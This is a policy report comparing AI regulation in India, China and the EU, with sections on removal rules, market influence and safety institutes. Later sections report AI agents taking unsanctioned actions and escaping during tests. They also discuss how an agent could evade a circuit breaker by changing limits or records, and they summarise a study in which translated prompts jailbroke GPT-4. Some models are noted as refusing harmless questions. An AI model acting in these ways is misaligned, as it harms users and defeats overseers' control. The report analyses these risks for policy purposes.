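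India's protection against state control is weaker for a single post than for a law. Many central and state officials can send removal notices, and each makes the first decision about what is unlawful. State authorities send most of the notices, so no one office sets a political line for the whole country. That makes a single national censorship policy less likely, but an officer in one state who judges poorly can have a post removed everywhere in India.

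India sets stricter deadlines for removing content, at two and three hours, while China's interim measures only require providers to act "promptly". Comparing deadlines alone is misleading because China relies much less on removal. Under the 2024 document, a provider screens what users type, which can stop a chatbot from producing an answer that would need to be taken down. The provider also suspends users who enter prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day.

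When a model produces illegal content, China also requires the provider to stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities. An Indian platform has no general duty to change the model.

The largest practical difference may be that in India the affected user or company can challenge a removal order in a high court, and reporters can publish what the government removed. Court challenges are slow and can fail, as X found in its first case against the Sahyog portal, but the Bombay High Court struck down the rule behind the government's fact-checking unit.

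China's interim measures let users complain to the provider or the authorities about an unlawful answer, but give nobody an equivalent right to complain that a model refused a lawful question. Companies and individuals can sue government agencies, but the courts work under the Communist Party's leadership and apply the CAC's rules, which they cannot annul. The state also licenses and censors news outlets. A developer that disagrees with the CAC therefore has little choice but to change its model.

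### The claim that India is moving towards China's model

India's rules since 2024 readily support the claim. Both countries now require labels and embedded metadata, expect platforms to screen uploads, and hold companies responsible for what their software allows. India has also built the Sahyog portal, and the proposed Rule 3(4) would let MeitY add duties without a vote or a public draft, much as the CAC already does.

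Companies' incentives in India and China have also become more alike, since the risk in both countries lies in removing too little content. India's rules require large platforms to employ a compliance officer who lives in the country and can personally face legal proceedings if the platform neglects its duties. An officer in that position will rarely want to defend a user's cartoon or similar content, so platforms can end up removing much of what a censor would.

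Some of these similarities are weak evidence that India is becoming like China. The EU also requires labels and machine-readable marks, and a democracy and a one-party state can have the same rule against fake nude pictures. The resemblance matters where the rule lets officials choose which political speech to remove, and where the speaker has no early chance to object.

Defenders of India's approach reply that courts, elections and a habit of withdrawing unpopular rules set the country apart from China. The habit of withdrawing rules is the weakest of these arguments. MeitY dropped the permission requirement and softened its draft labelling rules, but China's CAC also narrowed its rules on AI companions after consultation. Governments of every kind correct rules that prove unworkable or annoy industry. That is poor evidence that they would also give up a power they find useful against their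 critics, and MeitY has kept and strengthened its removal powers.

A better argument for distinguishing India from China is that India's ruling party can lose power in an election. The Bharatiya Janata Party lost its Lok Sabha majority in 2024 and now governs with allies. Because its rivals may one day control the same portal, an Indian ruling party has some reason for restraint that China's Communist Party lacks. But voters can only punish removals they know about, and users often never learn who ordered one. If notices reduce what the opposition can say during a campaign, they also weaken elections as a check on their use.

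The strongest argument that India's system differs from China's is that Indian courts can force the government to stop. Their record on this subject is mixed, and the challenges to Rule 4(4) are still pending. The two systems would differ much more if the Delhi High Court required notice to users and a quick hearing, but if it accepted secret notices and automatic copying as they stand, the argument based on the courts would be much weaker.

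The evidence so far supports the claim that India and China are converging on content removal, but not on model release. India has moved towards fast, automated removal at officials' request, but it has no filing system or political test for models.

The promised AI law could change this. If it required companies to test models before release, the subjects of the tests would matter far more than the requirement, which the EU also has and which would not alone make India more like China. If Parliament limited the tests to abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or making sexual images of children, officials would gain little control over opinion. If the law used the 2024 advisory's words about "bias" and the "integrity of the electoral process" without defining them, an official could fail a model for the kind of answer Gemini gave about Modi. The safest course would be to list the subjects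 in the Act itself and let a company appeal to a court before a refusal takes effect.

### One chatbot under three sets of rules

Suppose a foreign company trains a frontier model and launches a chatbot that also makes images. The chatbot has 50 million users in each of India, the EU and China, and a public gallery for users' pictures. One user posts a fake nude picture of a real woman there, and she complains. Later, hackers take over the chatbot and use it to attack a hospital. The table shows the company's main duties as of early December 2026, assuming the model exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

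| Stage | India | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | No permission, filing or compulsory model test. Terms of use, compliance and complaints officers in India, and measures to stop users making unlawful images | Technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content. Notice to the Commission, an EU representative, adversarial tests, risk reduction and security | Any telecom permits and foreign-investment approvals it needs. Tests of data, answers and refusals, then a security assessment and a filing that the CAC accepts |
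| At launch | Labels and metadata on realistic images, audio and video. Declarations from users who post to the gallery, and checks on them | Notice to users that they are talking to AI. Machine-readable marks on output, including text, and visible labels on deepfakes | Model name and filing number on display. Checks on users' identity and prompts. Visible labels and metadata, including on text |
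| After the woman's complaint | Removal within two hours. If an official notice follows, three hours to comply and a search for identical copies | No fixed deadline in the AI Act. Timely handling of her complaint under the EU's separate law on online platforms | Prompt removal, a halt to generating such images, correction of the model and a report to the authorities |
| After the attack on the hospital | Report to CERT-In within six hours | Report to the AI Office without undue delay, with corrective measures | Report within four hours if the incident is serious enough. Explanation of training data and algorithms if inspectors ask |
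| Maximum penalty | No fine based on turnover for breaking AI rules. Loss of safe harbour, and up to seven years in prison for defying a section 69A blocking order. Data protection fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees from May 2027 | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. 7 percent or €35 million for a banned practice, such as selling an image tool without reasonable safeguards against fake nudes | Closure of the service. Up to 10 million yuan for failing to stop banned content, and up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover for misusing personal data |

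In India, the company's obligations depend heavily on whether it has a gallery. If it does, it hosts other people's pictures and lets users interact, so it probably counts as a large social media platform. If it doesn't, it could argue that it is not an intermediary, and the two-hour deadline might not apply. In China, the company is responsible for its model's output with or without a gallery.

The company's choice of features also matters in China. If it added a virtual boyfriend, it would need a separate safety assessment and would have to keep children from using the feature. Latham & Watkins think the rules on AI companions probably do not apply to providers outside China. This would help the company little, because the interim measures do cover foreign services, and it could hardly reach 50 million Chinese users without a business in the country.

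The woman would get the fastest guaranteed response in India. The EU's rules would serve the hospital better, because only they would have required the company to test the model for dangerous abilities and protect it from theft before the attack. China's rules would have required the most work before launch, but much of that work would have been unrelated to the harm either victim suffered.

The closest real case is Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that Apple first released in October 2024. People in India could use it at once if they set their phones to American English, months before iPhone owners in the EU. *Apple Intelligence edges closer to China with Alibaba Qwen integration* (Li, 2026) reports that Apple passed an important regulatory step in China only in July 2026. Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman, announced in Shanghai on 15 October that the features had approval. China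 Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a test version was due that month with translation, writing tools and image cleanup, but without the AI version of the voice assistant Siri.

The records for Apple's new folding phone list filings for Apple's model and for models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Apple's filing number contains the digits 20250616, which may be a date, as the corresponding digits in Alibaba's numbers appear to be. If so, Apple's file was 16 months old when Cook spoke. The filing system cannot be the only cause of the two-year delay, because Apple also had to find a Chinese partner and adapt its product. But Chinese companies completed hundreds of filings in the same period, so the process is evidently much easier for some applicants than for others.

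## Whether India's number of users changes how companies deploy AI elsewhere

A company that offers a chatbot in many countries can build a separate version for each set of rules, or one version that satisfies all of them. With a single version, an Indian rule can change what users in Kenya or Canada see. Only China has more people online than India, but whether India's rules have this effect depends on how much Indian users are worth to the company and how much it costs to treat them differently from everyone else.

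### Many users, little revenue

About 1 billion people in India are online, according to *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* (Hairsine, 2026). *India's AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users* (poweredbyai.app, 2026), a repost of a TechCrunch article, gives estimates of AI use in January 2026 from the market research firm Sensor Tower. The table lists these estimates alongside what the AI companies have disclosed.

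| Service | Use in India | India's place among its markets |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 180 million monthly users | First by weekly users in November 2026 |
| Gemini | 118 million monthly users | About a sixth of the worldwide total that Google reported for late 2025 |
| Meta AI | 12 million monthly users of the separate app | First in mid-2024, helped by use inside WhatsApp |
| Claude | 7.2 percent of worldwide use in a 2025 Anthropic study | Second, after the United States |

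India recently became ChatGPT's largest market by weekly users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) reports that Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, said the number of users there had doubled since January. He gave no count. The latest is from February, when OpenAI (2026) announced that India had more than 100 million weekly users. India also has more students using ChatGPT than any other country, according to Dhruvaraj's *India is OpenAI's biggest student market globally* (2026).

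In 2025 India accounted for about 20 percent of the world's downloads of generative AI apps but only about 1 percent of spending inside them, according to the Sensor Tower data. At those shares, a download in India earned about a twenty-fifth as much as a download elsewhere. Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026) covers an earlier Sensor Tower report with a lower share of downloads, which would make the figure about a nineteenth. Americans spent only about 21 percent more time per week on the leading chatbot apps than Indians did, so the difference in revenue comes mostly from what people pay rather than how much they use the apps.

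The pattern extends beyond AI. TechRepublic's *India’s App Boom Has a Revenue Problem* (2026) puts revenue across all Indian apps at about $0.03 per download, compared with more than $0.20 in Southeast Asia and Latin America. These figures exclude web subscriptions and business contracts, so they probably understate what India is worth to OpenAI or Anthropic, though they would have to understate it many times over to close the gap.

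### Why companies gave subscriptions away

In 2025, three companies gave up some of this revenue in exchange for more users.

| Company | Free offer | Who could take it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | A year of Perplexity Pro, normally $200 | The 360 million customers of the telecom company Airtel, from July 2025 |
| Google | 18 months of its AI Pro plan | Customers of Airtel's larger rival Jio on eligible 5G plans, from October 2025 |
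| OpenAI | A year of ChatGPT Go, normally just under $5 a month | Anyone in India who signed up from 4 November 2025 |

ChatGPT's in-app revenue in India fell 33 percent in November 2025 and another 32 percent in December, a total drop of more than half.

In return for offering free plans, the AI companies got users before their rivals did. Someone who has used Gemini for homework for a year has a reason to stay when the free period ends. OpenAI and Google can also use consumers' chats to improve their models unless the user opts out. These chats are especially useful in languages such as Marathi or Odia, which have much less text online than English. Telecom companies benefit too, because a free AI plan gives customers a reason not to switch networks.

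The early results are mixed. Perplexity stopped offering the free year in January 2026, and Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026) reports that its Indian downloads then fell sharply while its revenue rose. OpenAI had closed its own offer to new users by late February. Its first free years ended in November 2026, so there is little evidence yet on how many of those users will pay. Singh called turning users into subscribers a challenge.

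The offers are good evidence that companies value Indian users more than their current 1 percent share of spending would suggest. But the future revenue they hope for would come from India. If an Indian rule made free users expensive to serve, a company could offer them less without changing anything for its customers in other countries.

### Five conditions for the Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread when companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Her 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*, sets out five conditions for it:

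1. The market is too valuable for companies to abandon.
2. The government has the expertise and the penalties to enforce its rules.
3. It makes stricter rules than other governments do.
4. The rules govern something that cannot move away to escape them. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can leave.
5. Companies find it costly or impossible to make a different product for each country.

A company has reason to follow a foreign rule at home when it must comply somewhere, cannot avoid the rule by moving, and would spend more running two versions than applying the strictest standard to everyone. If any of these conditions fails, the company has a cheaper option.

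Companies decide whether to stay in a market mainly by comparing what they earn there, or expect to earn, with the cost of complying with its rules. Suppose a chatbot company takes in $100 million a year from consumers in India and $2 billion from consumers in the EU, and one of the two adopts a rule requiring a product change that would cost $300 million to make worldwide. The company would probably pay that to stay in the EU, but in India it would look for a cheaper local fix, or leave if there were none.

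India's position improves as its market grows. Business Standard's *AI, entertainment push app revenue to record $345 mn in Q2* (2026) reports that spending in Indian apps of all kinds rose 35 percent in a year. At that rate, it would more than quadruple in five years. But India's share of AI revenue will grow only if its spending on AI rises faster than spending elsewhere, and Americans and Europeans are also buying more AI.

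India set a precedent when it banned TikTok in June 2020, after a deadly border clash with China. The app had about 200 million Indian users at the time, so the ban showed that the government will block a widely used service, which makes its threats more credible. But TikTok had earned only a small part of its income in India, and it reached a billion monthly users worldwide in September 2021 without the Indian market.

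India can enforce rules about content by issuing official notices and threatening to withdraw safe harbour. It is much less able to test AI models or make developers test them.

A company that already complies with the EU's AI Act would have to do little more to follow India's voluntary Guidelines, so the Guidelines cannot raise standards abroad. India's labelling rules are narrower than China's and the EU's, but India is stricter about how quickly content must be removed and about deceptive depictions of real people.

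A company cannot avoid India's rules for protecting people in India by moving abroad, because the IT Rules still apply if it serves them from California. Rules on how companies train models are easier to avoid. If India taxed training runs, developers could train in Singapore and offer the finished model to Indians.

Software companies can change many parts of a product for one country at low cost. They can hide a post from Indian viewers, show an extra screen to people uploading from India, or filter certain questions there. Training a second version of a frontier model or maintaining two image-generation systems costs far more. Rules that require changes to the model or generator itself are therefore harder to confine to one country.

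India thus comes closest to meeting all five conditions with a few rules on deceptive and sexual images. Its removal deadlines are the strictest part of its system, but they are among the easiest for companies to limit to India.

### Google's election limits, labels and Grok

MeitY issued its advisory on unreliable models on 1 March 2024, and on 12 March Google announced that it had begun restricting Gemini's answers about the Indian election. The restrictions then appeared in other countries that were holding elections, so they might look like an Indian rule that spread.

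The dispute over Gemini's answer about Modi cannot have been the origin of Google's limits on election questions, because Google had announced them two months earlier, in a December 2023 statement about the coming American elections. By the time of the March announcement, the limits were in place in both the United States and India. The dispute may have led Google to act sooner in India or to block more questions there. In April 2024, Meta blocked certain election-related words in the version of its assistant that it was testing in India. That restriction is more likely to have been a response to Indian conditions, but it initially applied only in India.

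Companies outside India were also working on labels and metadata before India required them. Google introduced its invisible watermark, SynthID, in August 2023. OpenAI began adding standard origin metadata to its images in February 2024, and Meta announced the same month that it would label AI images on its platforms. When India's labelling duty took effect in 2026, China already had one and the EU's was due within months, so a company that added metadata everywhere that year could have been responding to any of the three.

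Researchers could test for an effect specific to India by generating the same image from accounts in India, Kenya and Canada and comparing each file's metadata with that of files made before February 2026. If the unique identifier that India requires appeared in all three countries soon after the rule took effect, and before the EU's duty began, India's rule would be the most likely cause.

The Grok case is the strongest evidence of influence, because the product did change outside India. In January 2026, X stopped Grok from editing photographs to undress real people, and the restriction applied to all users, including paying ones. India's notice was among the earliest official demands, but Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about ten days, and Britain's regulator opened an investigation before X announced the change. India contributed to the pressure, but it is hard to tell whether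 X would have acted differently without the Indian notice.

X also limited part of its response by location, announcing that it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear where such images were illegal. Even though many governments objected to the same harm, the company planned some changes for everyone and others only where the law required them.

India's most ambitious attempt to change how a product is built has not worked. Since 2021 the IT Rules have required large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a message if a court or the government orders it. WhatsApp argues that this would require breaking the encryption that lets only the sender and recipient read a message. It sued, and in April 2024 its lawyer told the Delhi High Court that WhatsApp would leave India if it had to break encryption. India is WhatsApp's largest market,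 with more than 400 million users. The threat may have been a bluff, but the case shows that a rule does not necessarily spread to other countries even when a company cannot easily limit the change to one. The company may fight the rule or risk losing the market if it thinks the change would be damaging enough everywhere.

### Features that started or stayed in India

Indian customers have influenced AI products more clearly than Indian rules have. Although no law required it to, OpenAI used India as the test market for ChatGPT Go, its cheap plan. It launched the plan there in August 2025, extended it to Indonesia the next month and offered it worldwide in January 2026.

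Language could have a similar effect. *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026) reports that Singh said OpenAI's real focus in India was on Hindi and regional languages, and that he also mentioned voice features and products for cheap Android phones. A model that understands a farmer speaking Bhojpuri over a poor connection will probably also work better for Bhojpuri speakers in Nepal, and an app designed for cheap phones could be useful in Nigeria.

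Other features remain local. In October 2025, OpenAI and its Indian partners began a trial that let people pay for purchases inside ChatGPT through UPI, India's instant payment system. EconoTimes reports that Singh expected further announcements on UPI in late 2026. Few people outside India have a UPI account, so OpenAI has little reason to offer the feature elsewhere. OpenAI's models are also available through an Amazon service that processes requests inside India. This helps banks and government departments that want to keep data in the country, but makes no difference to users abroad.

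Indian rules can also keep a feature out of India. In 2026, MeitY objected to WhatsApp's plan for usernames and asked the company to postpone only the Indian launch. A company can usually meet this kind of demand by withholding a feature from users in India for a while, so people elsewhere may never notice.

### American chips, investment and trade pressure

India also depends on the United States, whose companies it regulates, for much of its AI technology. Most Indians who use a chatbot use an American one, many Indian start-ups build on American models, and the chips that train and run models in India come mainly from American designers such as Nvidia. The United States can restrict all of these. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries, including India, could import. The Trump administration dropped the plan in May,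 but India had seen how quickly its chip supply could become subject to negotiation.

In August 2025, President Donald Trump threatened countries with tariffs and limits on chip exports if their digital taxes or rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. The same month, he raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 percent.

India has given way on some digital measures. It abolished its 6 percent tax on foreign companies' online advertising revenue in April 2025, while it was trying to avoid American tariffs. In 2023, it announced that companies would need a licence to import laptops, but switched to a lighter system after American officials and manufacturers objected. In February 2026, India and the United States announced the framework of an interim trade agreement, in which they promised to address burdensome barriers to digital trade and expand trade in graphics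 processors.

MeitY nevertheless published its binding rules on AI-generated content within a week of that announcement, so American pressure does not stop India from regulating American platforms. That pressure has worked best against taxes and import restrictions, which obviously cost American companies money, while India has kept its powers over what its citizens see. The promised AI law could resemble either a trade restriction or a content rule. The US government would find it hard to oppose a duty to remove fake nude images, but a compulsory payment for training data or a preference for Indian models would look much more like a trade barrier.

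Google announced a $15 billion investment in an AI data centre hub in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh in October 2025, and Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for India two months later. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI will be the first customer of a Tata data centre business that plans to begin with 100 megawatts of capacity and could reach 1 gigawatt. Companies can threaten to go elsewhere before they build, but the government gains leverage afterwards because they cannot move the buildings. That leverage helps India enforce its rules at home, but it gives companies no reason to apply them in other countries such as Brazil.

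### What domestic models and subsidised computing change

The IndiaAI Mission is the government's main attempt to reduce this dependence. Its subsidised chips cost Indian researchers and companies about 65 rupees an hour, well below the usual commercial price. The government wants to increase the number of chips from about 38,000 to 100,000, according to its explainer *India AI Governance Guidelines*. AIKosh, the Mission's online library, holds more than 9,500 datasets and 273 models for particular sectors.

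These resources are useful for farming or health applications, but small by the standards of frontier developers. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips, about as many as India's target for the whole country two years later. Indian users also share their chips among many projects.

In October 2026 the government discussed adding another 10,000 processors, according to *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026). It also planned to guarantee use of the chips for up to five years, which should make buying them less risky for data centre companies. India is also exploring its own processors for inference (running a finished model). These could keep services operating if imports became scarce, but developers would still need foreign hardware to train large models.

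The Mission has already supported domestic models. In February 2026, Sarvam AI, which received access to thousands of the Mission's chips, presented a 105-billion-parameter model built for Indian languages. Such a model could strengthen the government's bargaining position without matching the best American ones. If Indians could switch to a reasonably good domestic chatbot, they would lose less if the government blocked a foreign one, and the foreign company would have more reason to obey. The government's plans to favour Indian models in defence and other sensitive sectors would have a similar effect.

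A foreign company afraid of losing its Indian users could follow India's rules only in an Indian version of its product, so greater compliance in India would not necessarily give the rules more influence abroad. An Indian developer is more likely to carry the rules abroad, because it would design its product for India first and might not bother to remove the metadata the rules require when selling to foreign customers. Indian models could therefore spread the rules if they sold well in other countries, but they do not yet do so on a large scale.

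### Which Indian rules are likely to spread

Where a company puts a rule into effect is a better guide to its reach than how many Indians the rule protects.

| Indian rule | Where the company applies it | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata and identifiers in AI-made files | In the system that generates the file | Worldwide, since the EU and China require similar marks |
| Measures against fake nude images | In the model and its filters | Worldwide for the worst uses, by location for others |
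| Visible labels | In the file or on the viewer's screen | Mixed, because an on-screen label can vary by country |
| Declarations by people who upload content | On the upload screen | Mostly India, unless a company already asks everyone |
| Removal after an official notice | In what viewers in India can open | Almost always India only |

Metadata is the Indian requirement that companies are most likely to apply elsewhere, because it is easy to add to every file, most users never notice it, and other large markets require something similar. It also travels with the file. If someone in Pune makes a picture and sends it to a cousin in London, the identifier goes too, unless an app removes it on the way. India's influence would be much weaker if it required a format that conflicted with European or Chinese standards, because companies would then have a reason to keep the Indian system separate.

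India could also spread its methods by giving software away. MOSIP, an open-source system for national identity cards developed in Bengaluru, is used in the Philippines, Morocco and several other countries. Governments that wanted a ready-made way to record consent for AI training could likewise adopt India's DEPA. They would choose it because it was cheap and useful, regardless of how much ChatGPT earns in India.

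Indian removal orders rarely change what platforms show in other countries. A platform that receives an order can hide the post from viewers in India and leave it up everywhere else, as Meta did with the millions of items it restricted in the first half of 2026. Platforms have a strong reason not to remove the post worldwide, since it may be lawful, or even constitutionally protected, in the United States.

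The main exception would come from the courts. In 2019 the Delhi High Court ordered Facebook, Google and Twitter to remove defamatory videos about the yoga teacher Baba Ramdev worldwide if they were uploaded from India, and to block them only in India if they were uploaded from abroad. The companies appealed. If Indian courts applied that reasoning to takedown notices from officials, an Indian police officer could stop someone in Paris from reading a post uploaded in Mumbai. Companies would then have to choose between disobeying an Indian court and enforcing Indian speech law worldwide.

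## What India adds to safety testing and international agreements

India could influence how safe AI products are abroad, even though its rules rarely change them. Its researchers could test models in languages that foreign developers neglect, and its diplomats could help write the agreements that other governments sign. Officials say India is already doing both. Critics think the government mainly wants more people to use AI and leaves others to address the most severe risks.

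In September 2026, amid calls abroad for a pause in AI development, MeitY sources said India would not slow down, because it focused on applications, not frontier models, according to Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable answer for India's own developers, few of whom are near the frontier, but it should reassure Indian users less because many rely on frontier models built in other countries.

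### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke model", in which universities, research institutes and companies join a central hub and take on projects. This design suits a country whose AI researchers work at many separate institutions, since the hub does not have to hire them. It suits the testing of frontier models less well, because a developer that shares a secret model a few weeks before release will want to work with a permanent team on secure computers rather than with academics on project grants.

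While MeitY was planning the institute, a member of Parliament asked whether it would advise or regulate. The government's answer, in Rajya Sabha (2024), mentioned a consultation on the institute's "framework, scope, and operational model". Ravindran's committee later recommended an advisory role, with no power to give companies orders. Under the committee's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the institute would test AI systems, draft standards, train officials and represent India in international forums.

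Officials disagree about whether the institute fully exists. The committee called it "recently established" in November 2025, and Prime Minister Modi listed it among India's safety measures in February 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Safety Institute is dedicated mechanism for ethical, safe, and responsible deployment* (2026). But Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that on 7 October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, described the institute's formal constitution as still to come. A week earlier, Hindustan Times had run an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). Most likely, the institute operates as a programme inside the Mission and is not yet a separate organisation. The government does not appear to have published a staff count or budget for it.

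The Mission's "Safe & Trusted AI" pillar funds this work with a little over $2 million for five years. Singapore gives its institute S$10 million a year, about three times India's five-year amount. The Mission as a whole has spent slowly. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the government cut the Mission's 2025–26 allocation from 20 billion rupees to 8 billion and budgeted 10 billion for the following year. With the 192 million spent in 2024–25, that makes about 18 billion rupees in three years, less than a fifth of the five-year total. The government could therefore give safety much more money without increasing the Mission's total budget.

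The pillar has funded 13 projects so far. The early ones included work on bias, privacy, explainable AI and tools for auditing algorithms. In October 2025 the Mission chose five more from over 400 proposals, including Anvil, a tool for finding security weaknesses in language models, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). SuperKalam's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026) lists work at IIT Jodhpur on machine unlearning, which aims to remove particular information, such as the scan of a patient who has withdrawn consent, from a trained model.

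These projects are useful, but their published subjects do not include the abilities that worry frontier developers most, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In 2024, researchers at IIT Bombay and elsewhere published IndiBias, which measures social biases in English and Hindi models and which many people would count as a safety benchmark. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October 2026 that India had "not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark". Because of IndiBias, his complaint is too harsh if taken literally, but it is more defensible if he meant a benchmark that developers in other countries routinely use.

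### Access to models before release

Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the obvious comparison for India's institute because both are advisory and neither has the legal power to make a developer provide a model.

| | India | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Announced in January 2025 | Founded in November 2023 |
| Money | About 205 million rupees over five years for the whole safety pillar | £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute |
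| Staff | No published figure | More than 100 technical staff |
| Frontier models tested before release | None reported | Several since 2024, including models from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |

In April 2024, many developers had still not given the British institute access to their newest models. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Developers cooperate partly because the institute's staff can find faults that the developers missed. India could therefore seek the same access without waiting for a new law, but it would first need testers whose help companies want.

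Early access matters because the developer can fix what testers find before releasing the model. Anyone in India can test a model after release, but by then fraudsters can use it too.

Testing frontier models also carries risks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the British institute disclosed 19 cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Since this happened at one of the best-funded institutes in the world, an underfunded Indian one should not begin with the most capable agents. It would do better to start with safer tests that other countries cannot easily run themselves.

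The international network of safety institutes could help with this. Governments agreed to form it in Seoul in May 2024, and its members run joint tests and compare methods. The Carnegie Endowment points out that India was not among the founding members, although it had signed the Bletchley and Seoul statements endorsing such institutes. The committee wants the institute to represent India in the network. That would give Indian researchers access to other countries' methods at little cost, but the institute needs staff who can take part.

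### How the Guidelines treat loss of control

Ravindran's committee lists loss of control as one of six main categories of risk, along with malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks and threats to national security. It also warns that advanced systems may "create covert protocols" to communicate with one another and could cause a "disruptive loss of control".

Foreign readers may misunderstand the committee's term "systemic risks", which refers to disruptions to the AI supply chain, such as those caused by a few dominant companies or a geopolitical crisis. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same term for large-scale harm from a very capable model. If India and the EU signed an agreement to reduce "systemic risk", India could honour it by buying chips from more suppliers while the EU tested models for their ability to help with cyberattacks.

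The committee's main remedy is human oversight at critical decision points. Suppose an AI system helps run a state's electricity grid and recommends cutting power to a district to prevent a wider failure. An engineer would review the recommendation and could reject it before anyone loses power.

Some systems act too fast for this. The committee's example is high-speed share trading, where it suggests circuit breakers, automated checks or built-in limits. On the grid, a circuit breaker could be a separate program that returns control to the engineers if the AI tries to disconnect more than 2 percent of customers within a minute. In critical sectors, the committee also wants regular testing and records that investigators can check.

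These are sensible precautions against an AI system that makes mistakes. They would do less against a capable agent pursuing a goal its operators didn't intend, because it might change the limit, alter the records or act through an unmonitored system. The circuit breaker therefore has to be outside the agent's control, a condition the committee does not discuss.

The precautions also apply mostly to organisations that use AI. The escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened during the developers' own tests and involved no Indian bank or power company. To reduce the risk of such escapes, a government has to address developers' security and what their models can do. The committee recognised that people could lose control of AI but gave India few ways to address that danger where models are developed. It set no level of capability at which a developer should take extra precautions,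 and its six categories do not mention biological or chemical weapons.

### The incident database

The committee's most promising safety proposal is a national database of AI incidents. It would connect smaller databases run by sector regulators and other authorised bodies, all in the same format so that analysts could search them together. Companies, public bodies and individuals could report harm confidentially and "without the threat of penalties".

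A hospital that finds its AI triage tool has been sending women with heart attacks to the back of the queue may quietly switch the tool off if it expects a fine, while other hospitals go on using it. If its managers can report the problem safely, analysts may notice similar reports from other cities and warn every hospital that uses the tool. American aviation has worked this way since 1976. Pilots report dangerous mistakes to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator, and can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation.

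A non-binding document cannot guarantee that protection, because a regulator could still penalise the hospital and a court could order it to hand over the report. The patients also have a legitimate interest in finding out what happened. A law could resolve this by protecting the report while letting patients prove the same facts from medical records.

There is no sign that the database exists yet. The committee planned the preparations for the short term and the database for the medium term. The government's February 2026 explainer, also called *India AI Governance Guidelines*, still listed it as a recommendation, and there were no reports of a launch by early December.

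In September 2026, MeitY sources said that a duty to report AI safety incidents already "exists today", according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). Rediff reports that the ministry was tightening its reporting norms. The sources probably meant the duty to report cyber incidents to CERT-In, which covers a hacked chatbot but not a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm herself or a triage tool that is biased against women. Reporting is also compulsory, and companies can be punished for not complying, so this duty cannot replace a system meant to encourage people to admit mistakes.

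Until India's database opens, researchers depend largely on public sources. Schwab and colleagues cite the international AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. An incident that only a local Odia newspaper covers, or that nobody reports, may never appear in it. Each year without India's database also delays the country's planned classification of AI risks, which depends on such evidence.

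### Safeguards in Indian languages

Developers train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests by showing it many examples, most of them in English. The chatbot may have learned to read and write Bengali from the web but not learned as well when to refuse requests in Bengali. Filters that screen questions and answers can have the same weakness.

Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University showed in 2023 how large the difference could be. They translated 520 harmful requests with Google Translate and sent them to GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time.

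| Language | Harmful requests GPT-4 went along with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 1 percent |
| Hindi | 34 | 6.5 percent |
| Bengali | 69 | 13.3 percent |
| Zulu | 276 | 53.1 percent |

An attacker who tried each request in Zulu and three other languages with little online text succeeded with 79 percent of the requests. The attacker does not need to speak these languages, because software can translate the requests and the answers. A weakness in Bengali therefore puts people in London at risk as well as people in Kolkata.

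GPT-4 is long out of date, so these figures do not describe current models, but more recent tests suggest that the problem has not disappeared. In 2025, Singapore's institute led a test of two openly available models in ten languages, including Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The test covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm.

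Nine governments and institutions took part in that exercise, including Kenya, France and the European Union, but India did not. Foreign institutes tested models in Telugu without India's institute, although nearly all of the language's roughly 80 million native speakers are Indian.

Two benchmarks from 2026 cover more Indian languages. One of them, IndicSafe, tested ten leading models with 6,000 prompts in 12 languages on subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics. Agreement between languages on whether an answer was safe was only 12.8 percent, and the share of safe answers varied by more than 17 percent across languages. Some models also refused harmless questions, which could prevent someone from getting medical advice in Assamese.

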